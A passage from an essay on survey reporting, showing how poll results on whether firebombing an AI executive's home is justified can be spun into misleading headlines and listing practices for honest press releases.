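In March, 2 percent of attentive people had called it justified. In September, five of the 69 very liberal people under 30 did. A news site could run this:

> Nearly one in four Americans won't rule out firebombing AI bosses, as young liberals lead 50 percent surge

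Every number in the headline comes from the data. "Nearly one in four" is the 23 percent of all respondents who chose anything except "definitely not justified", most of whom said "probably not" or didn't know. The young liberals are five respondents, and the surge is a rise from 2 to 3 percent among attentive respondents, which is within the margin of error. The surge also uses a different group of respondents and a different counting rule from the 23 percent figure.

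A sound headline is duller:

> Poll: 2 to 6 percent of Americans say firebombing an AI executive's home would be justified

The story under the headline could begin: "Among US adults who passed attention checks in September, 3 percent said the attack would be justified, 91 percent said it wouldn't, and 6 percent didn't know. In March, 2 percent said it would be justified, and the difference could be due to chance. When the victim was the head of a supermarket chain, 2 percent called the attack justified, which is too close to the AI figure to establish a difference." The headline's range is wider to allow for sampling error and for the people who failed the checks.

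Researchers who want to reassure people can distort a result as badly as those who want to alarm them. They would be wrong, for example, to announce that 97 percent of Americans reject the attack, since 6 percent of the attentive respondents didn't know.

Real headlines make the same mistakes. In October 2025, according to Morris, NPR described a "striking change in Americans' views on political violence" because agreement that Americans "may have to resort to violence" had risen from 20 to 30 percent in 18 months. The change is large, but the statement, like PRRI's, is partly a forecast. Robert Pape, who directs the Chicago Project on Security and Threats, told Jacobson that "tens of millions of Americans support political violence" while 75 to 80 percent abhor it. This gives supporters as a number of people and opponents as a percentage, which makes the smaller group sound enormous. As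 a number of people, 75 to 80 percent is more than 200 million adults.

Most of these mistakes are easier to prevent in the press release than to correct afterwards. The researchers should:

- Name the act and the victim in the first sentence, and never shorten them to "violence".
- Publish the share for every answer, including "don't know", with and without the people who failed the checks.
- Print the result for the comparison victim next to the AI result, in type of the same size.
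- Give changes in percentage points, and say plainly when a change could be chance.
- Give no percentage for any group with fewer than 400 attentive people. Even at 400, the margin of error on a 3 percent result is about 2 points after weighting.
- If they turn a percentage into millions of people, do the same for those who said the attack wasn't justified.
- Publish every wave on a date fixed in advance, including the waves in which nothing changed. If only alarming waves come out, the public record will show tolerance for violence rising even when it isn't.
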